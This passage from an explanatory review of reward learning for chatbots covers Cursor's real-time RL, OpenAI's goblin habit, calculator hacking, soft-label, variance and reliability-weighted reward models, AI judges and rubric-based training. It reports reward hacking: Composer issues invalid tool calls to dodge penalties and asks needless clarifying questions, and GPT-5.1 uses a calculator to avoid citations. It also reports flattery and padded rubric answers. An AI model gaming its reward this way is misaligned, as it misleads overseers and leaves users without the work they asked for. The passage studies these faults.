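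Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly released parameters together received 29.7%. LMArena replies that any developer may submit models, that it shows the best ones more often for users' benefit, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

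### Rewards from what users do

Another option is to reward a model for what users do after an answer, which may depend less on flattery. Cursor, a programming software company, does this with its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, trains on them, and releases the next version as little as five hours later. In trials, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

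The agent also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so those examples could never count against the agent. Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success gained 1 point and failure lost 1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.4 points on average, whereas a discarded attempt would lose nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

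Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged the agent from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Both problems came from the rules that converted user behaviour into rewards, not from labelers with bad judgement or a network that had misread their choices.

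Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because users trying to get work done won't tolerate it. This is plausible for programming, where broken code soon causes trouble, but less convincing for personal advice, where a user may leave satisfied and never learn that the advice was bad. Jackson and colleagues also say that their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it didn't.

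### How a habit spread beyond its reward

A reward meant for a small part of a chatbot's traffic can affect the rest. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, a safety researcher who happened to have seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the two words.

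The numbers didn't seem alarming until March 2026, when GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then found that the word was concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of the traffic.

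The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage, but even a small one can matter after a lot of training.

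It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, or whether it came from human comparisons, an AI judge or something else. The people or model behind the reward may have judged each answer correctly, because one goblin in a playful reply can be charming. The problem was repetition, and a reward that scores each answer separately can't penalise a metaphor for appearing in thousands of others.

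OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other. This evidence is stronger than what OpenAI offers for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and tracked the increase through training. It hasn't reported retraining the model without the reward to see whether the increase disappears.

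The habit probably also reached later models through their training examples. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for the next round of training. If a reward favours answers that mention goblins, some of those answers end up among the examples, and a model trained to imitate them starts out with the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

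OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. Creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the published evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reused examples from any direct effect of the reward. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. The formatting habits that Wang and colleagues tracked in public models also stayed at their new level after the preference stage ended.

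### Faults that users don't report

Mentions of goblins in a chatbot's replies are easy to recognise, and GPT-4o's flattery eventually became easy to recognise too. A learned habit that users don't notice, or notice and enjoy, is much less likely to lead to an investigation, and a company may not publish what it finds. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often rewards teach chatbots unwanted habits.

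OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, tracks several deceptive behaviours, including two that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1: using a calculator tool to avoid citations and asking for unnecessary confirmations. The second resembles Composer's needless questions, but the card's list doesn't give a cause for either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls the first "calculator hacking" and describes it as a new form of reward hacking.

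In GPT-5.4, calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. A tester who read 1,000 randomly chosen responses would have about a 70% chance of seeing no cases. ChatGPT has so many users that this rate would still affect a very large number of people. OpenAI used an AI model to grade the responses, so the measured rate depends on that model's judgement.

Williams and colleagues propose a way to find such behaviour before release. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count cases of known kinds. They say the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but they ran it when they already knew about the behaviour.

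For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly about 84% of the time. Among those that OpenAI's standard tests with difficult prompts also covered, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases and the tests in 7. But its forecasts of the actual rates in GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as in the previous model.

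Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which it put at 1.7 per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the true rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which can be in the tools or in how the replies are generated. They calculate that without these differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even an accurate simulation would need an auditor that recognises the fault. The graders count known kinds of fault, which are disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving a user about a tool, so they would not count a fondness for goblins.

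## Trials of other ways to use or replace human labels

Standard training fits one score to one human choice per pair of responses. Developers who want something better can learn something different from the human labels or have a language model do the labelling. Researchers have compared many such methods with standard training, mostly on small models and often using another model to decide which result is better.

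### Keeping the split in the label

If three of five labelers choose answer A and two choose answer B, a developer usually records only that A won. The loss is then −log P(A preferred to B), which keeps shrinking as the gap between the scores grows. Other pairs hold the network back to some extent, but nothing in this label tells it to stop widening the gap. A soft label records the share of votes instead, and the loss becomes

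loss = −0.6 × log P(A preferred to B) − 0.4 × log P(B preferred to A)

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which means a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A wider gap increases the loss because of the two votes for B, so training narrows the gap.

Training on the five votes as separate labels gives the same average loss as training on the vote share, so the two methods are equivalent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already trained reward models on every label, which made the models less confident but no better at telling contested pairs from uncontested ones. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of what people in general prefer. A three-to-two vote for A is compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the population preferring A.

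Even with a soft label of 60:40 in favor of A, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 98% of the time at β = 0.1. As with the mild preference for longer answers, a light KL penalty lets the policy turn a small difference in reward into a near-certainty.

A related method uses the split to set a margin. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a number m from the gap before computing the loss:

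loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − m))))

With ten votes, m is 1 if all ten agree, 0.2 if they split six to four, and 0 if they split evenly. When the gap between the two scores is 1, the push to widen it has a strength of 50% for a unanimous pair and 31% for a six-to-four pair, compared with 27% under the ordinary loss. Unanimous pairs therefore end up further apart. But the loss still sets no target gap for contested pairs and keeps pushing their scores apart, though less strongly than for unanimous pairs.

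Padmakumar and colleagues say the votes should ideally come from people. Because relabelling existing datasets would cost too much, they asked Llama 3 70B for ten votes on each pair, with some randomness to imitate a group of labelers. They then trained a small DeBERTa reward model with the margins and compared it with one trained without them. The test had 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers averaged their estimates.

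The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the other 44. The increase is encouraging, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in each correlation with 106 pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. The estimates are also an indirect measure of success, because they are three people's guesses about what others would choose.

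### Predicting a spread

A gap of 0.41 can mean that two answers are nearly alike and people hardly care, or that the answers are very different and people care a lot but disagree. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish these cases because it gives each answer only one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version it outputs a mean and a variance, and in another it outputs probabilities for a set of score levels. A wide range is a sign that the choice depends on something missing from the data, such as the labeler's needs or instructions. Developers can also train the policy to avoid answers that some people would score very low.

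In the version with a mean and a variance, each answer's score follows a normal distribution, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If both standard deviations are 1, a difference of 0.36 in the means predicts a 60:40 split. If both are 5, it takes a difference of 1.79.

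Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone can't separate these possibilities, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no prediction. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, each prompt could even have its own multiplier without changing the predictions. A large standard deviation on one prompt therefore need not mean more disagreement than a small one on another.

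They solve this by adding two coarse labels for single answers, which record whether an answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. The probabilities of clearing the two bars determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. An answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.

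Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models used as judges. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on several datasets in which more than one labeler or judge had voted on each pair. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, for two of those datasets. The last row uses the smaller DeepSeek judge.

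| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with two bars | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

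Predicting a variance brought no clear benefit without the bars. With them, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4 points or more over the best alternative, but on PPE-P it changed by about a point in either direction. The extra labels may explain much of the gain, because they include a strong model's ratings of each answer, which the other reward models in the table lacked. A fairer test would give an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same information. The predicted variance is also hard to interpret as disagreement between people, since part of it comes from a single model's scores.

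Fang and colleagues then optimised a policy with 1 billion parameters against the reward models trained on MultiPref, using a larger reward model as the gold model. In best-of-n, the three versions without bars performed about the same. In reinforcement learning, gold reward soon fell for the majority-label model and the plain mean-and-variance model, but held up with the two bars. In best-of-n, gold reward was also higher when they scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Under this scoring, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 ranks below one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because its tenth percentile is −1.6 and the other's is −0.1. This guards against the reward model's errors in much the same way as a penalty for disagreement in an ensemble. The experiment can't show whether it also protects people with minority tastes, because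 the gold model has only one set of preferences.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale instead of using a normal distribution. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's rating is higher. If A is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 9 and B always deserves a 5, the prediction is 50%, and the two peaks show that A is divisive. The 32-billion-parameter reward model averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. On PPE-P, however, the Bradley–Terry model led by 68.3% to 63.9%. The two models differ in size and underlying language model, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether the predicted peaks correspond to real groups of labelers who disagree.

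### Trusting some labelers more than others

Soft labels count every vote equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how reliable each labeler is. The method assumes that every pair has a hidden true verdict (A, B or a tie). It estimates these verdicts from the votes, giving more weight to labelers with higher estimated reliability, then re-estimates each labeler's reliability from how often their votes match the verdicts. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

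The result can overrule a majority. Leave ties aside and suppose that two labelers who are right 60% of the time choose A, while one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of B are

(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 4

so B is the true verdict with a probability of 80%. Huang and colleagues drop the pairs that come out as ties and give the rest more weight when reliable labelers agree. With their scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous pair counts about 1.8 times as much as an evenly split one.

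They tested this by training policies with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons, using DPO and two similar methods. On MultiPref, the method raised the Llama policy's win rate under DPO from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a policy's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and the win rate reported here is adjusted for length. *RE-PO* (2025), which also estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 labelers, reports a rise from 36.7% to 41.1% with a similar Llama policy. Both results measure an AI judge's preferences, so they can't establish that labelers would prefer the new policies.

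Most of the gain came from changing the labels rather than weighting them. When Huang and colleagues used only the weights, the win rate was 35.8%, almost the same as under plain DPO. The new labels alone raised it to 37.5%. They also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so the method seems to work largely by discarding contested pairs. Removing the pairs in which labelers had expressed the least confidence gave a win rate of 36.1%.

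The results on HelpSteer2 support this reading. The dataset doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label for a pair as one labeler, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions and argue that the substitution captures something useful. But about 1,000 crowdworkers supplied the labels, so a position's reliability score can't describe any one person. The DPO win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

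Reliability weighting addresses labels that don't reflect the labeler's judgement, such as careless ones. But it infers carelessness from disagreement with other labelers, not from inconsistent answers to repeated questions, so someone with consistent but unusual taste will also look unreliable. The method reduces that person's influence, even though Huang and colleagues say the hidden verdict is a statistical summary and not a single objectively correct answer.

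### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer who thinks such a labeler is different rather than mistaken can fit the reward model to groups or individuals. One way is to train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Another is to give the network a description of the labeler along with the prompt and the answer. The description can be a group, a demographic detail or a list of numbers inferred from the person's earlier choices. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, but the score now depends on who is asking. In the college adviser example, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant could score high for students who need aid and low for the rest, and the majority's labels would no longer outweigh the minority's.

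Fang and colleagues cite five papers from 2024 to 2026 that take this approach. It directly addresses the limitation behind the Borda theorem, that one score has to serve everyone, but it needs far more data about each person. A typical participant in PRISM made 19 comparisons. If someone chose the shorter answer in 13 of them, the long-run rate at which they would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 87%, so the data wouldn't establish even that they prefer shorter answers. The network therefore has to infer most of a person's preferences from those of people who seem similar. The members of a group chosen in advance may not be similar enough, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found the full range of values in every country they surveyed.

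Personal rewards also don't correct errors of judgement, and could make them worse. A reward model fitted to someone who likes advice that takes their side would learn to score flattery highly for that person, even if labelers as a group preferred balanced advice.

### Asking an AI judge

A language model can replace the labeler in two ways. It can pick the better answer in each pair, and the developer then trains an ordinary reward model on its choices. Or it can grade the policy's answers during training, and the grade is the reward. AI judges don't get tired, and a developer can afford to have them judge every answer.

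Language models aren't perfectly consistent judges, however. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had them judge the same items three times. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations often used to compare chatbots, Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge, but it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. If only two verdicts were possible, any two of its runs would agree about 74% of the time. People asked to choose again after three days made the same choice 68% of the time.

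*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much higher consistency than *Rating Roulette* did on the same benchmark. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa on which 1 means perfect agreement. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 0.992, while *Rating Roulette* had measured 0.563. The studies may have used different versions of the model, instructions or amounts of randomness, so a consistency figure applies to a particular set-up more than to a model in general.

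A judge can also be consistently wrong. That Qwen judge had the highest agreement between runs on MT-Bench, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the items there and 37% on the harder JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, but it changed its verdict after a swap on only 3.5% of the items there and 2.0% on JudgeBench.

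Repeated votes in the same order can't reveal this fault, but they help with random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges the same questions 50 times and treated the majority verdict as the reference. On average, a judge needed 11 votes for their majority to match that reference with 95% probability. The reference is the judge's own usual opinion, so this measures stability without involving human judgement. The study also warns that forcing a judge to pick a winner can exaggerate the evidence that two answers differ in quality.

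### What happens when a policy trains on a rubric

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something an answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The AI judge checks the answer against every criterion. The reward is the weight of the positive criteria the answer meets plus the weight of the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the main symptoms, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for inventing a statistic. An answer that names the symptoms, doesn't mention a doctor and invents a statistic earns 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

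Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy this way on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). To check the judges, they had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics. They counted a training judge's approval of a criterion as an error only if all three models rejected it.

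The two judges scored fairly similarly when compared with human experts. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weights passes and failures equally, the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, the strong judge scored 80 in both, and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81. The two judges differed much more when used in training. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

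The judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but didn't make the required point. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32. A rise followed by a fall is typical of overoptimisation, and the better judge reduced the problem considerably.

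Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the policy before training with the policy trained on medical questions under the strong judge. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show where the trained policy did worse.

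| Quality rated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics help explain why, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalised errors or other faults. Under such a rubric, a sentence that might satisfy one more criterion is usually worth adding, even if it might be false. During training, the policy met more of the criteria about content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those about faults. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and they haven't yet trained on rubrics with a different balance.

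The comparison without the rubric may exaggerate the damage. The judges' instructions listed conciseness as a quality to rate and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it describes almost exactly the trained policy's fault. On HealthBench's prompts, the same kind of comparison was much closer, and the judges preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the cases that had a winner. No people compared the answers, and each set-up had only one training run.

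The training rubrics in this study came from RubricHub, a collection that a program generates from reference answers, so nobody had necessarily considered what a bad answer to each question would look like. Having experts write the rubrics without time pressure might avoid the problem of hurried labelers. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight in their rubrics to faults, more than twice the share in RubricHub, but nobody in this study trained a policy on the physicians' rubrics.

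Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end. This method can detect that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy is never trained on the same rubric twice.

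### Finding flattery in the reward and removing it

Anthropic's published constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used the constitution to guide AI judges, then examined what the judges' choices rewarded.

The researchers had a language model turn the constitution into 329 criteria, and used 89 that varied enough in their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of candidate answers on these criteria and separately ranked the same answers with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced the ranking. This produced a reward model whose preferences anyone can read as a list of weights.

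The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, meaning that its rankings favoured more sycophantic answers, contrary to the text guiding them. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so this pattern doesn't hold for all AI judges. A positive weight may also partly reflect another quality, such as warmth, that tends to accompany agreement.

One likely reason is that sycophancy is hard to see in a single answer. If a user says they love a poem and the model praises it, the model might have praised it anyway. Gaebler and colleagues therefore scored this criterion by having the model answer again with the user's opinion removed from the prompt and checking whether its assessment changed. A judge that ranks answers to the original prompt, like a labeler in ordinary RLHF, cannot make this comparison.

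Once the researchers could see the weight given to sycophancy, they could change it. They set increasingly strong penalties on sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and trained the models to imitate those answers. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. This test needs no AI judge to decide which answer is better, so its results are more convincing than most of those above. Some difference remained even with a strong penalty, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

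In a second experiment, the researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations, such as steering women towards occupations that mostly employ women. Policies trained with ordinary reward models adopted the bias, and it spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender but no way to express which gender should benefit, so the reward model could hardly learn the stereotype. The same restriction would also stop it from learning a legitimate preference that the rubric doesn't cover.

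Explicit weights can thus correct an error that the judges shared, which more labels or a better network could not do. But someone has to suspect the error, write a criterion for it and decide which direction is right. Changing a weight can also make a model worse in other ways. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also complied more with harmful requests.

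These policies only imitated the best answers from a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning would let a policy search for new answers that score well, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues' policy came to produce its long lists. Gaebler and colleagues leave testing with reinforcement learning to future work. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any correction of this kind with at least two starting models under best-of-n or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy.
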